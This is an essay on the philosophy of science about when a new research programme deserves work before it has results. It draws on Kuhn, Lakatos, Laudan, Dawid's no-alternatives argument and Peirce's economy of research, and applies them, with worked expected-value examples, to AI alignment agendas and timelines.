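# Committing to a research programme before it can be judged

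## Why a new research programme cannot yet be judged by its own standards

A research programme is a series of theories that share central assumptions and a plan for developing them. Newtonian mechanics was one, and so was the early quantum theory of the atom. Scientists usually judge a programme by its record of problems solved, measurements matched and new facts found. A new programme has little or no record, and it can only gain one if somebody works on it, often for years. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about what could justify choosing to do that work. Many now use the term *pursuit-worthiness* for how far a theory or programme deserves further work. People in young fields, such as research on the safety of artificial intelligence, face this choice in practice because they must pick between lines of work that have few results to compare.

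Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) contains the best-known statement of this difficulty. The book is about changes of *paradigm*, the beliefs, techniques and model solutions that a scientific community shares. Kuhn wrote that someone who adopts a new paradigm early must often do so "in defiance of the evidence provided by problem-solving".

Kuhn's argument rests on how poorly theories that eventually won did at first. Until Kepler, Copernicus's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets scarcely better than Ptolemy's. Lavoisier's first chemistry of oxygen could not account for the new gases that chemists kept finding, and his opponent Priestley used this against him. Defenders of an old theory can usually stretch it to cover whatever the new one handles better, as Tycho Brahe did with an earth-centred system that was geometrically equivalent to Copernicus's.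 A new theory may also lose explanations that the old one provided. Copernicus, for example, destroyed the accepted account of motion on Earth without replacing it. Experiments that now look decisive, such as Foucault's pendulum for the rotation of the Earth, mostly came after scientists had accepted the theory. Kuhn concluded that there would have been very few revolutions if hard-headed judges had compared theories only by the problems they had solved. The choice has to rest on future promise, and he held that a person can make it only "on faith".

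These examples show that somebody had to start before the evidence was in, since otherwise there would have been no evidence. But nearly all of them are theories that were eventually accepted, so they don't show how often such a start succeeds. Kuhn himself remarked that people who leave a tradition for aesthetic reasons alone often turn out to have been misled.

### The parts of a research programme

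An early supporter seldom takes up just a single theory. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, described the larger unit, the research programme, in his long essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). In a story from the essay, a physicist before Einstein's time uses Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, with the accepted starting conditions, to calculate the path of a newly found planet. When the planet departs from that path, the physicist does not give up Newton. He supposes that an unseen second planet is pulling on the first, works out its mass and orbit, and asks an astronomer to look for it. No existing telescope is strong enough, so the astronomer spends three years building a bigger one, but finds nothing. The physicist then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet. When a satellite detects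 no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. He continues to propose explanations until somebody finds something or everyone forgets the matter.

Each of these moves is logically permissible. The predicted path follows from Newton's laws, the starting conditions and the assumption that nothing else is interfering, so a straying planet shows that at least one of these is false, but not which. Lakatos called assumptions like Newton's laws the *hard core* of a programme, meaning the central assumptions that its members agree not to give up when a prediction fails. They instead change the auxiliary assumptions, which he called the *protective belt*. Here these are assumptions about the number of planets, the clearness of space and the reliability of the instruments.

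Astronomers have made the same move in practice, both successfully and unsuccessfully. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier traced irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had calculated it would be. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit Newtonian predictions, he proposed another unseen body, nearer the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the discrepancy. The two proposals had the same form, and when Le Verrier made each one, astronomers could not have told from the rules of the Newtonian programme whether it was correct.

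A programme also has a *positive heuristic*, a partial plan for which problems to tackle next and how to modify the theories. According to Lakatos, Newton began with a fixed, point-like sun and a single point-like planet. That model contradicted his own third law of motion, by which the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets but ignored the forces between them. Next he gave the bodies size, which raised mathematical problems that delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. He then added spin, followed by the forces between planets, and began to look anxiously at the data only at about this point. He had made the earlier changes because of theoretical difficulties that he could have foreseen from the outset. This account is open to dispute. Lakatos himself records that Hans Reichenbach attributed the delay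 in the *Principia* to a wrong figure for the Earth's circumference, which made Newton's calculations disagree with observation.

Lakatos would judge a research programme by its successive versions. The programme is progressive if they predict new facts and observations confirm some of these predictions; otherwise it is degenerating. A programme in its first version has no successive versions to judge. It may not even have a settled hard core, since Lakatos conceded in a footnote that hard cores form through a long process of trial and error, which his essay does not discuss. His account therefore offers least to someone deciding whether to join a programme at the beginning.

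### Working on a theory without believing it

Newton must have known that his first models were false, as Lakatos remarks, but he spent years on them anyway. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), his account of scientific rationality, the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. *Acceptance* means treating a theory as true, or as well supported by evidence, while *pursuit* means working on it to develop and test it. According to Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness* (2013), Laudan held that pursuit takes place at the start of a research tradition (his nearest equivalent to a programme), when scientists explore a theory long before it qualifies for acceptance over its older rivals.

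Laudan based acceptance of a research tradition on how effectively it has solved problems, and pursuit on how fast that effectiveness is growing. As Lichtenstein (2021) explains in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, a tradition can therefore meet either standard without meeting the other. But no one can measure the rate of growth until the tradition has begun to solve problems, so Laudan's criterion for pursuit is no more useful than Lakatos's when a programme begins.

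*Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup 2017) describes pursuing a hypothesis as including testing it, calibrating its empirical parameters, resolving its conceptual problems, drawing out its implications and applying it to new domains. A scientist can do all of this without believing the hypothesis. *How to defend a theory without testing it* (Achinstein 1993) uses Niels Bohr as its case. Bohr developed a model of the atom in which electrons moved in stable orbits round a nucleus, although the well-confirmed electromagnetic theory of Maxwell and Lorentz implied that such an atom should collapse. He set the contradiction aside for the time being. Nobody could consistently have accepted both theories as true, but a physicist could work on Bohr's model while relying on electromagnetic theory.

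Reasons to pursue a theory can even conflict with reasons to believe it. Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting false theories, compared the claim that all planets move in circles with the claim that they all move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any evidence that refutes the ellipse claim also refutes the circle claim, but not the other way round. The circle claim is therefore less probable. Popper preferred such bolder claims, as long as nothing had yet refuted them. Nyrup observes that this preference is reasonable as advice on what to test first, though it seems baffling as advice on what to believe.

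Šešelja and Straßer read Kuhn's passage on faith as being about pursuit. They distinguish between a scientist's conviction that a theory is true or the best in its domain, her conviction that it is the best one for her to investigate, and her judgement that it deserves somebody's work. They argue that Kuhn overlooked the last of these, a judgement she can make about several rival theories at once. On this reading, she can work on a new programme without faith that it will succeed, as long as she has some reason to think that finding out is worth the time. Many early supporters do have faith, and it may help them persevere, but it doesn't justify the work.

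The distinction also offers another way to interpret some old scientific disputes. Using examples from sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology, Lichtenstein argues that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is currently more successful are often disagreeing about which one is more worth developing.

### How standards of success can be missing

A reason to find something out is of little use without a way to do it. A research programme can lack *standards of success*, the tests and measures people would use to judge its results, for quite different reasons, and what would supply them depends on why they are missing.

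Sometimes a research programme cannot yet be judged because nobody has derived a prediction that would test it. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that a white spot should appear at the centre of the shadow of a circular disk, but Fresnel had not noticed this. Siméon Poisson, who at first opposed the theory, worked out the consequence and thought it absurd. Experiment then revealed the spot, and French resistance to the theory suddenly collapsed, according to Kuhn. Until Poisson did the calculation, nobody could apply this severe test. A programme's critics can supply the missing mathematics as well as its supporters can. The result is not always a *novel prediction*, a prediction of something not already known or expected. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, and Einstein seems not to have anticipated that his theory would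 account for it so precisely.

In other cases people have a prediction but lack the instrument to test it. Copernicus's theory suggested that Venus should show phases like the Moon's, but no one could see them until the telescope was available, some sixty years after his death. The physicist in Lakatos's story spends most of it waiting, first for a telescope and then for satellites. Money and engineering can end such a wait, but the theory behind a new instrument may itself be half worked out and barely tested, as Lakatos notes. A failure to see the predicted planet may then be as much a reason to doubt the instrument as to doubt that the planet exists.

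A programme is harder to judge when tests exist but the work itself will change them. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. His programme rested on the idea that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms. Many measured weights were not whole numbers, so by the best chemistry of the day the claim was false. Its supporters answered that the samples were impure and worked to improve the methods of purification, which meant overturning the theories behind those methods one after another. The results improved but were never good enough. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's theory had no foundation. Marignac, another chemist, immediately replied that the remaining differences from whole numbers might come from imperfect methods.

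The dispute depended on the assumption that chemical means can separate any two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's school dropped this assumption after 1910. Atoms of different weights can behave identically in every chemical reaction, and only physical methods can separate these atoms, which chemists now call isotopes. The careful chemists of the nineteenth century had been measuring mixtures of isotopes. Frederick Soddy, who helped bring about the change in thinking, compared their measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

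Lakatos held that there was never any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from this case. He warns that his version is a rational reconstruction, a history tidied to bring out its logic. The real Prout denied any anomalies and gave chlorine an atomic weight of exactly 36. The revision that rescued the hypothesis was a side-result of a distant programme. Supporters of any failing theory can also say that the standards will turn out to be wrong.

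Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a history of thermometry, describes people who revised their standards under tighter control. Their problem was circular, because testing whether mercury expands evenly as it warms means comparing its expansion with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer one already has reason to trust. Early investigators trusted the bodily sense of hot and cold just enough to build thermoscopes, which show warmer and colder without numbers, and then trusted the thermoscopes over sensation where the two conflicted. Fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, made numerical scales possible. In the 1840s Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass failed this test at high temperatures, and air thermometers did much better.

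William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature from thermodynamic theory, without reference to any particular substance. To use the definition, he and James Joule had to measure how far real gases depart from the theory's ideal gas, and they did so with ordinary thermometers. Their results were used to correct the gas thermometer. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which people start from a standard they cannot fully justify, build on it, and use what they have built to correct it. The investigators always had a provisional standard of temperature while they worked, though never a final one, and a thermometer could fail the test Regnault demanded.

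A whole field can lack standards, not just one programme within it. A field is *pre-paradigmatic* when its members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Kuhn wrote that in this period many schools compete, and evidence of progress, except within a school, is very hard to find. He thought that members would stop worrying about whether they were really doing science when they agreed on what they had accomplished, and that no definition of "science" would help.

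Many researchers apply the word to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, though others dispute this. Alignment research programmes, usually called agendas, often lack standards in every way described above. Some concern systems far more capable than present ones, and nobody has worked out what they imply for systems that can be run today. When an agenda does yield a definite claim, such as that a training method gives a model the intended goal, researchers can observe the model's behaviour but have no accepted instrument for measuring its goals. The meaning of "goal" may also change as the work goes on, much as that of "pure element" did.

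## Signs of promise that exist before results

Someone who cannot yet judge a research programme by its results can still look for signs that results will come. Philosophers have proposed many such signs. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on pursuit-worthiness, reproduces an incomplete list of seven proposals from a 2022 paper by the philosopher Jamie Shaw.

All of them leave something for the judge to decide. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer write in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that it is rational for someone to pursue a theory if and only if doing so is conducive to a set of goals. The answer can therefore depend on who would do the work and what they want from it. The judge can be someone else, such as a historian who asks whether geologists in Alfred Wegener's day had good reason to work on his theory of continental drift, using only the standards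 of the time.

### Recent success

Laudan's sign of promise is the rate of problem-solving, which can help only with a programme that already has a record. A judge has to count the problems researchers have solved over some recent period and decide how much each one matters. The rate also partly reflects how many people have been working on the programme.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation, attracted intensive research in the decade after 1915. It stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when physicists pushed it outside the mainstream, and revived in the later 1950s with more researchers and more results. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) points out that if a theory had to progress quickly to be worth pursuing, general relativity would not have deserved further work during those thirty years. Slow progress may mean only that most scientists are working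 on something more fashionable.

The episode doesn't refute Laudan, because he offered rapid progress as a sufficient reason for pursuit, not a necessary one. A slow programme might still deserve work for some other reason. The episode does show that slow progress alone is a poor reason to stop. But nobody in 1940 could have told from the rate of progress whether general relativity had stalled temporarily or for good, and the example is persuasive partly because we now know it revived. Dividing the number of solved problems by the number of researchers would give a fairer measure, but in a field that most people have left, a single good paper could change the result completely.

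### Fertility and potential coherence

Whitt (1992), in *Indices of Theory Promise*, denied that rapid progress is even sufficient. She observed that scientists often appeal to a theory's promise when they decide what to pursue, and that philosophers had said little about how to assess it. She proposed that a theory is worth pursuing if it is empirically fertile and conceptually viable. Roughly, a theory is fertile if it gives researchers the means to extend it, for example to new phenomena or predictions, and viable if its ideas are clear and consistent enough to work with, or could be made so.

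Whitt (1988), in *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal*, described three ways a theory's conceptual resources can improve. Researchers can refine its concepts, borrow concepts from theories in other domains, or use the theory to connect more kinds of fact. She also gave empirical research a larger part in solving conceptual problems than Laudan had. So someone who finds a conceptual muddle in a new theory can also ask whether anyone has a way of working on it.

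Fertility is hard to recognise early. The surest evidence is that a theory has already led to new work, which raises the same problem as Laudan's rate. A judge who doesn't want to wait must estimate from the theory's content what people could do with it. A vague theory that suggests many questions may then look fertile even if it never settles any of them.

In 2014 Šešelja and Straßer tried to say more exactly what a judge should estimate. They began from Laurence BonJour's coherence theory of justification, on which beliefs are justified by fitting together and supporting one another. Cabrera's *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* reports that, on their view, a theory is worth pursuing to the extent that it is *potentially coherent*. It should have some prospect of explaining the phenomena in its domain and of becoming free of contradictions, even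 if it has some at the start. It should also have potential *inferential density*, the prospect of many inferential links within the theory and with other knowledge. Finally, it needs a *programmatic character*, which means that its supporters have methods and hints for developing it, much as in Lakatos's positive heuristic.

Šešelja and Straßer wanted scientists to keep working on new theories because accepted theories sometimes fail, and a field then needs alternatives. They would judge whether a new theory is worth developing mainly by what it might explain. What it fails to explain would matter much less, though it would count heavily against accepting the theory. Wegener's theory offered one explanation for several sorts of geological fact, which was a reason to work on it even while geologists had no agreed account of what could move a continent. In the early 1930s the Dutch geologist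 Felix Vening Meinesz concluded from new measurements that convection currents must develop inside the Earth, and these might be what moved the continents.

Estimates like these require a good knowledge of current science. Šešelja and colleagues call this background the *cognitive horizon*. It includes the problems scientists are working on, the anomalies they face and the methods they respect.

Potential coherence suits ideas that might become accepted theories, but it works poorly for toy models, which researchers build knowing that they are false. Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation, for example, deliberately and grossly distorts what it represents. Duerr and Fischer use such models to argue that an idea can be worth working on even if it has no prospect of acceptance. The word "potential" is also vague, because almost any new theory could turn out to be coherent and the criteria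 do not specify how likely this has to be.

### Weighing one virtue against another

Criteria can favour different theories. One theory may look better on explanatory power and its rival on consistency. If the judge has no view about which criterion matters more, Šešelja and colleagues would call the two theories incomparable, and there may be no single best candidate.

Duerr and Fischer try to explain how a judge could reach a reasoned preference. They follow the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who called for an economy of research, in comparing what an idea might yield with what working on it would require. They express both in terms of *theoretical virtues*, the features by which people compare theories, and call their proposal the *virtue-economic account*.

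The benefits are the virtues that an idea has or may reasonably come to have. The list of virtues is open-ended and comes largely from Kuhn. It includes accuracy, explanatory power, the power to unify separate phenomena, consistency, internal coherence, fit with other knowledge, fertility and simplicity. An idea is worth more if it is likely to have more of these virtues, or to have them to a higher degree. Some benefits are indirect, such as a better technique of measurement or calculation that comes from work on a failed theory.

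Duerr and Fischer treat virtues such as simplicity and unifying power as signs that work on an idea will serve the aims of science. They therefore don't need to settle whether these virtues are also signs of truth, which many philosophers doubt. Darwin traced the variety of living things to common ancestry, and Einstein traced a set of odd coincidences in nineteenth-century physics to the structure of space and time. On the virtue-economic account, the prospect of success was enough to justify working on both ideas, but accepting them required stronger evidence.

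Duerr and Fischer use "costs" to mean the mental effort that the work would demand of an ideal scientist, not money. An idea that fits established science takes less effort to develop because researchers can borrow results. The modern synthesis in evolutionary biology, for instance, brought together genetics, zoology and palaeontology, and gave people in each field new lines of inquiry. Mathematical simplicity also makes an idea easier to work on. Their example is the standard model of cosmology, which fits a wide range of data with six or seven free parameters. A strong positive heuristic spares researchers from inventing every next step, and a close analogy with a familiar field lets them reuse its tools. Duerr and Fischer also include an opportunity cost, the virtues that neglected alternatives might have had. Simplicity and heuristic power affect both costs and benefits, so a judge has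 to take care not to count the same merit twice.

Duerr and Fischer imagine the judge as an ideal scientist who has all the relevant knowledge of the time, wants only what science aims at and chooses the best means to it. Nobody meets this description, but Duerr and Fischer would give a real person's verdict more weight the closer she comes to it in expertise and impartiality. They think funding agencies already look for these qualities in expert referees, and sometimes find them.

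Even expert and impartial people may weigh the virtues differently. Laudan had complained that if every scientist has a private set of reasons for preferring theories, the choice becomes arbitrary. Duerr and Fischer respond with a procedure in which the evaluator draws up a *virtue matrix*, a list of virtues with their relative weights, and checks it against *exemplars*, theories that she regards as outstanding achievements. If her weights rank a theory she considers a failure above the modern synthesis, which she considers a triumph, she must change the weights or reconsider her opinion of one of the theories. She also compares the matrix and the exemplars with her wider views about science, such as a high regard for novel predictions or a liking for deterministic mechanisms. She adjusts all three until they fit together, a method that philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*.

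The outcome is a judgement rather than a calculation, so two careful people can still disagree. Duerr and Fischer conjecture that most would largely agree, because they would choose similar exemplars, such as relativity and Bohr's model of the atom. They also think that the account can contradict prevailing opinion. They suggest that, with moderate weights on simplicity and conservatism, a rival to general relativity was more worth pursuing than Einstein's theory until the late 1910s. This example is awkward for them because general relativity is one of their own exemplars. It does not refute them, since a theory worth pursuing can still fail, but it shows how much the verdict depends on the weights.

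Checking the weights against exemplars is also weak because exemplars are all successes, and the evaluator knows they are. To find out whether a virtue is a sign of promise, she would also need to know how many ideas had that virtue at the start and failed. Duerr and Fischer think exemplars are especially useful when they had rivals, which helps a little. But they present their account as a proposal for others to apply and give no detailed case studies, so it is not known how well its verdicts would have picked out successful programmes.

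### When nobody can find an alternative

The philosopher Richard Dawid has pointed to a sign outside the theory itself, in the history of the search for a better one. His main case is string theory, which describes the basic constituents of matter as one-dimensional strings whose vibrations give rise to the different particles. It might unite gravity with the other three known forces. As Cabrera explains, a direct test would need energies several orders of magnitude beyond what present accelerators can reach. The theory also seems to allow some 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, and physicists don't know which one describes our universe. String theorists nonetheless formed one of the largest communities in theoretical physics. In a 2013 book Dawid defended their trust in the theory, partly by arguing that it was the only live option for unifying the forces.

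Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, put this reasoning into the language of probability. Let T be the claim that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have looked long and hard for an alternative and have not found one. An alternative must solve the same problem under the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data, and make distinguishable predictions for some future experiments. F supports the theory if learning F raises the probability of T:

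P(T | F) > P(T)

The theory itself does not predict F, so the two need a link. Dawid and colleagues supply one with the unknown number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. If there are few, a search is more likely to fail, and the theory that scientists do have is more likely to be adequate. The proof rests on five conditions:

- For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search would carry no further information about whether the theory is adequate.
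- The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem. "Difficulty" here covers everything else that affects the search, including the cleverness of the scientists and their mathematical and experimental resources.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- A larger number of alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
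- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, both with a probability above zero, the smaller number makes the theory more likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure more likely.

Under these conditions, a failed search for alternatives to T always raises the probability of T. This holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as one is not certain that there are.

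Invented numbers can illustrate how much a failed search for alternatives might support a theory. Suppose that there are either no alternatives or several, with equal probability, and that the theory has an 80% chance of being adequate in the first case and 20% in the second. Its overall chance before the search is then 50%. The search must fail if there are no alternatives, and suppose that it would fail half the time if there were several. After it fails, the probability that there are no alternatives rises to two-thirds, and the theory's chance rises to 60%. If the problem were so hard that the search would fail 95% of the time even with several alternatives, the same failure would raise the theory's chance only to about 51%.

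Dawid and colleagues recognise that a failed search for alternatives to a theory may be stronger evidence that the problem is too hard for present science than that the theory is adequate. Which conclusion it supports more depends on probabilities that will vary from scientist to scientist.

*A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) removes one worry about the theorem by proving a more general version that does not assume the number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question, since it cannot convince an empiricist who does not already believe in non-empirical confirmation. The philosopher Tushar Menon argued that the support is significant only if one tunes the starting probabilities implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering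 to Be Significant?*, replied that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field, but this is of little use to a young field that has no successes yet.

How thoroughly physicists have searched for alternatives also matters. The physicist Lee Smolin, a critic of string theory, blames groupthink and career incentives for his colleagues' failure to develop any. If he is right, their failure is only weak evidence that there are no good alternatives, because too few people looked.

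Cabrera thinks that both sides in the string theory dispute confuse reasons to believe the theory with reasons to pursue it. Some critics treat the lack of predictions as a reason to give the theory up, which does not follow. Defenders speak of "trust" in the theory, which can mean either believing that it is true or judging that it deserves more work. Cabrera argues that Dawid's arguments for string theory, including the failure to find alternatives, work better as reasons to pursue it. But Cabrera reports that Dawid explicitly called them reasons to believe at a workshop in Munich in 2015.

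Cabrera argues that the two kinds of reason differ in more than strength, so whether a theory deserves pursuit doesn't depend only on whether its probability passes some modest threshold, perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Cabrera cites cases like that of Bohr's atom. General relativity and quantum theory in their present forms contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet physicists are right to pursue both. Practical limits also matter, since nobody ought to pursue a theory whose equations would take ten million years to write down, however probable it is. A defender of the threshold could reply that it should apply to the chance that the work will lead to a good theory, whether or not the present version is true. That is a sensible amendment, but the theorem of Dawid and colleagues concerns the adequacy of the present theory, so the theorem would no longer settle whether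 to pursue that theory.

A lack of alternatives gives some practical reason to pursue a theory. A physicist who wants to unify the forces gives up little by working on the only known candidate. But the lack of alternatives is also a reason for somebody to look for another candidate. Smolin accepts that string theory is worth pursuing and complains mainly that it gets too large a share of physicists' attention.

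### Whether any criterion can be justified in advance

Apart from Laudan's rate, these criteria judge a new idea largely against what people already know. Shaw asks whether a challenge from Paul Feyerabend, the Austrian-born philosopher who opposed fixed rules of scientific method, undermines even minimal criteria for deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. In hindsight, Galileo's programme was among those most worth pursuing, but it was not consistent in any meaningful sense with the accepted knowledge of his time, so a judge who insisted on such consistency would have rejected it.

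Looser criteria might have recognised the promise of Galileo's work. The more serious difficulty is that a programme, or discoveries made elsewhere, can overturn the standards by which people judged it. Chemists judged Prout's hypothesis by a notion of pure elements that physicists later revised. *What Should We Do in Science?* quotes Shaw as writing that the proper horizon would be "the result of the pursuit, rather than a precondition for it". If so, people can recognise research worth pursuing only in retrospect.

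The same essay answers that this argument assumes that science will change radically, which may or may not happen. It also distinguishes predicting a result from predicting that the work will produce an answer. Nobody knows whether fusion power will be commercially useful, but people can estimate whether the planned experiments are good enough to find out. This distinction helps less with a programme whose members don't yet know what an answer would look like.

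Another gap in the Feyerabendian argument is that even if any benchmark could be overturned, most may never be. A fallible criterion might still pick out good programmes more often than chance, and only a record of past choices, including failures, could show whether it does.

Shaw does not reject criteria altogether. He thinks people can predict the development of science with some success in some contexts, and he proposes a framework for identifying where criteria may make research more efficient. A funding panel that compares extensions of a well-established theory is probably in such a context. A panel that judges a programme meant to replace the concepts its members use has far less basis for a prediction, though it may still be able to estimate the cost of a first attempt.

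## Working out whether an early bet is worth its cost

An idea can be worth trying before one that looks more promising if a first attempt at it costs less. Peirce, whose work the virtue-economic account draws on, wrote about this for decades. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) describes Peirce's "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879) as an economic model for selecting research projects, and thinks it has a claim to be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

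In a 1901 text reprinted in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013), Peirce wrote that disproving a single hypothesis may take several able people their working lives. There may be an infinite number of other hypotheses about which scientists know next to nothing. Scientists can't test them all, so it matters which ones they test first.

Peirce's *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) recommends testing a hypothesis that takes two or three days to check before one that takes a month, even if the quick one seems a good deal less likely. Suppose, for example, that the quick hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true and takes 3 days to test, while its rival has a 40% chance and takes 30 days. At most one of them is true, and the search stops once a test confirms one. A scientist who starts with the quick test will still need the long one 90% of the time, so she should expect to spend 30 days in all.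 If she starts with the long test, she should expect to spend 31.8 days, so testing the less likely hypothesis first saves her 1.8 days on average.

Peirce also distrusted judgements of likelihood, which he thought were mostly subjective. In *The Uncertainty of Scientific Results* he describes a likely hypothesis as one that agrees with our preconceived ideas, and errors in those ideas are what a scientist is looking for. He preferred the hypothesis that would be easiest to refute if it were false. He allowed exceptions, and would tell a man who claimed to be able to turn lead into gold that he had no time to make gold. Even then, the improbability mattered only because it made the test a poor use of "money, time, thought, and energy".

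Peirce's rule works best for hypotheses that a test can settle. A research programme can seldom be judged in a few days, because its members can change the protective belt when a prediction fails. Slow programmes might also never get a turn if everyone did the quickest work first. Peirce's *Economy of Research* partly answers this second problem by arguing that as people learn more about a question, each further piece of knowledge tends to be worth less and cost more. He advised starting with the study that repays its cost best, continuing until a second would repay its cost equally well, and then working on both. A slow programme's turn would come when the quick ones had become less rewarding. Peirce also thought that a research fund should spend most of its new money on opening new fields.

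### The value of being able to quit

The simplest way to set the chance of success against the cost is to calculate an expected value:

expected net value = probability of success × value of success − cost

A hypothetical research programme has a 5% chance of being sound, meaning its central ideas would work if fully developed. Success would be worth 100, and the full programme costs 10. Committing to all of it at the start has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5, so on these numbers nobody should do it.

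Now suppose that people can spend 1 on a first stage and look for an early sign of success before they decide whether to spend the remaining 9. The sign appears in 90% of sound programmes and 20% of unsound ones. They continue only if they see it. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Total spent | Value gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, sign appears | 4.5% | 10 | 100 |
| Sound, no sign | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
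| Unsound, sign appears | 19% | 10 | 0 |
| Unsound, no sign | 76% | 1 | 0 |

The sign appears 23.5% of the time. When it does, the chance that the programme is sound rises from 5% to 4.5 ÷ 23.5, or about 19%, and continuing is worth about 19 − 9 = 10. Without the sign, the chance falls below 1%, and continuing would lose more than 8. Overall, the expected gain is 4.5 and the expected spending is about 3.1, so the staged bet is worth about 1.4.

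The whole improvement, from −5 to +1.4, comes from quitting, since the programme is no more likely to be sound than before. Quitting saves 9 in about three cases out of four, but it also means abandoning a sound programme in one case out of two hundred. If people carried on whatever they saw, the bet would again be worth −5.

Being able to quit helps only if the sign distinguishes sound programmes from unsound ones. If it is equally likely in both, the chance of soundness is still 5% after the first stage, and spending another 9 on a 5% chance of 100 loses money on average. People who have paid for the first stage should then quit with a loss of 1, and would have done better not to start. They do much worse if they trust a useless sign. Suppose that 90% of programmes, sound or unsound, attract enthusiastic recruits and publish papers in their first years. People who treat this as the sign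 will continue 90% of the time and lose about 4.6 on average.

Members of a programme without standards of success can leave at any time, but nothing they observe can help them decide whether to leave or stay. They have therefore lost what made a small chance of success worth betting on, which was the ability to quit if the work went badly and continue if it went well. "Let's just try it and see" is a weak argument for such a programme unless someone can describe what results would count as success or failure.

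So money may be better spent on improving the test than on more of the programme. In the example, cutting the rate of false signs from 20% to 10% would add about 0.9 to the value of the bet, almost as much as the first stage costs.

### When failure is worth something

The formula above gives no value to failure, which is often too harsh. In Nyrup's model of pursuit, rejecting a false hypothesis has value, as does accepting a true one. Misleading evidence counts as a loss, since it may lead a scientist to accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. A scientist who has no opinion before or after the work gains nothing. In this model, a hypothesis can become *more* worth testing as it becomes less probable, for instance when it would be easy to refute if false but hard to confirm if true.

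Nyrup also recalls Peirce's comparison of research with the game of twenty questions, in which a good question narrows the field whatever the answer is. Peirce advised choosing hypotheses that are as close to even bets as possible. His willingness to test unlikely ideas is compatible with this advice if we consider how long each test takes, because a quick test of a long shot may give researchers more information per day, even though an even bet gives them the most per question.

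Including the value of failure gives a longer formula, in which p is the probability of success:

expected net value = p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of failure − cost

A *no-lose argument* is a claim that both values exceed the cost, so p hardly matters. Physicists had such an argument for seeking the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, needed the Higgs boson, but nobody had seen it. Without it or something in its place, the theory's equations gave probabilities greater than 100% for certain collisions at energies of around a trillion electronvolts. The collider could explore such energies, so physicists could expect to find either the Higgs boson or signs of something unknown that did the same job. They found the Higgs boson in 2012.

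The argument was unusually good because an established theory implied that there was something to find and roughly where. It did not extend to physics beyond the Standard Model. Many physicists hoped for and expected evidence of that too, but Fischer (2025) notes in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* that they have found nothing conclusive so far.

The argument does not carry over easily to the proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider, either. It would need a new tunnel about 91 kilometres round, and the plan covers more than 70 years. Some physicists object that this machine has no clear hypothesis to test. The philosopher Michela Massimi answers that physicists also explore, and that they learn by ruling possibilities out. Fischer agrees, but he asks for versatile equipment, a reasonable cost, and some reason to expect relevant insights from the range an experiment would explore.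 He does not conclude that physicists should build the collider. The plan would tie up enormous resources for decades, during which new findings will raise questions nobody can foresee. Physicists could reconsider after the first of the plan's two phases, before a second machine goes into the same tunnel, but by then some 35 years would have passed since preparations began.

Supporters of a young research programme can rarely promise that failure will be informative, because they would have to say in advance what a failure would rule out. If a small group works for ten years and produces nothing, the idea may be wrong, or the problem may have been too hard for a group that size to solve in that time.

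### What a deadline does to the sum

Sometimes a result is useful only if it arrives by a deadline. The expected value of success is then its full value multiplied by the chance of finishing in time. The staged bet above breaks even when success is worth about 69, so a sound programme needs at least a 69% chance of meeting the deadline.

Many alignment researchers think they face such a deadline. Once AI systems can do all AI research and development without people, progress may be so fast that later alignment results come too late to be used. Forecasts of when this will happen differ greatly. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares scenarios in which full automation arrives by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A contributor to *Broad Timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives full automation about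 a 25% chance of arriving in less than two and a half years and 50% in less than five. The researcher Ege Erdil has defended timelines of several decades.

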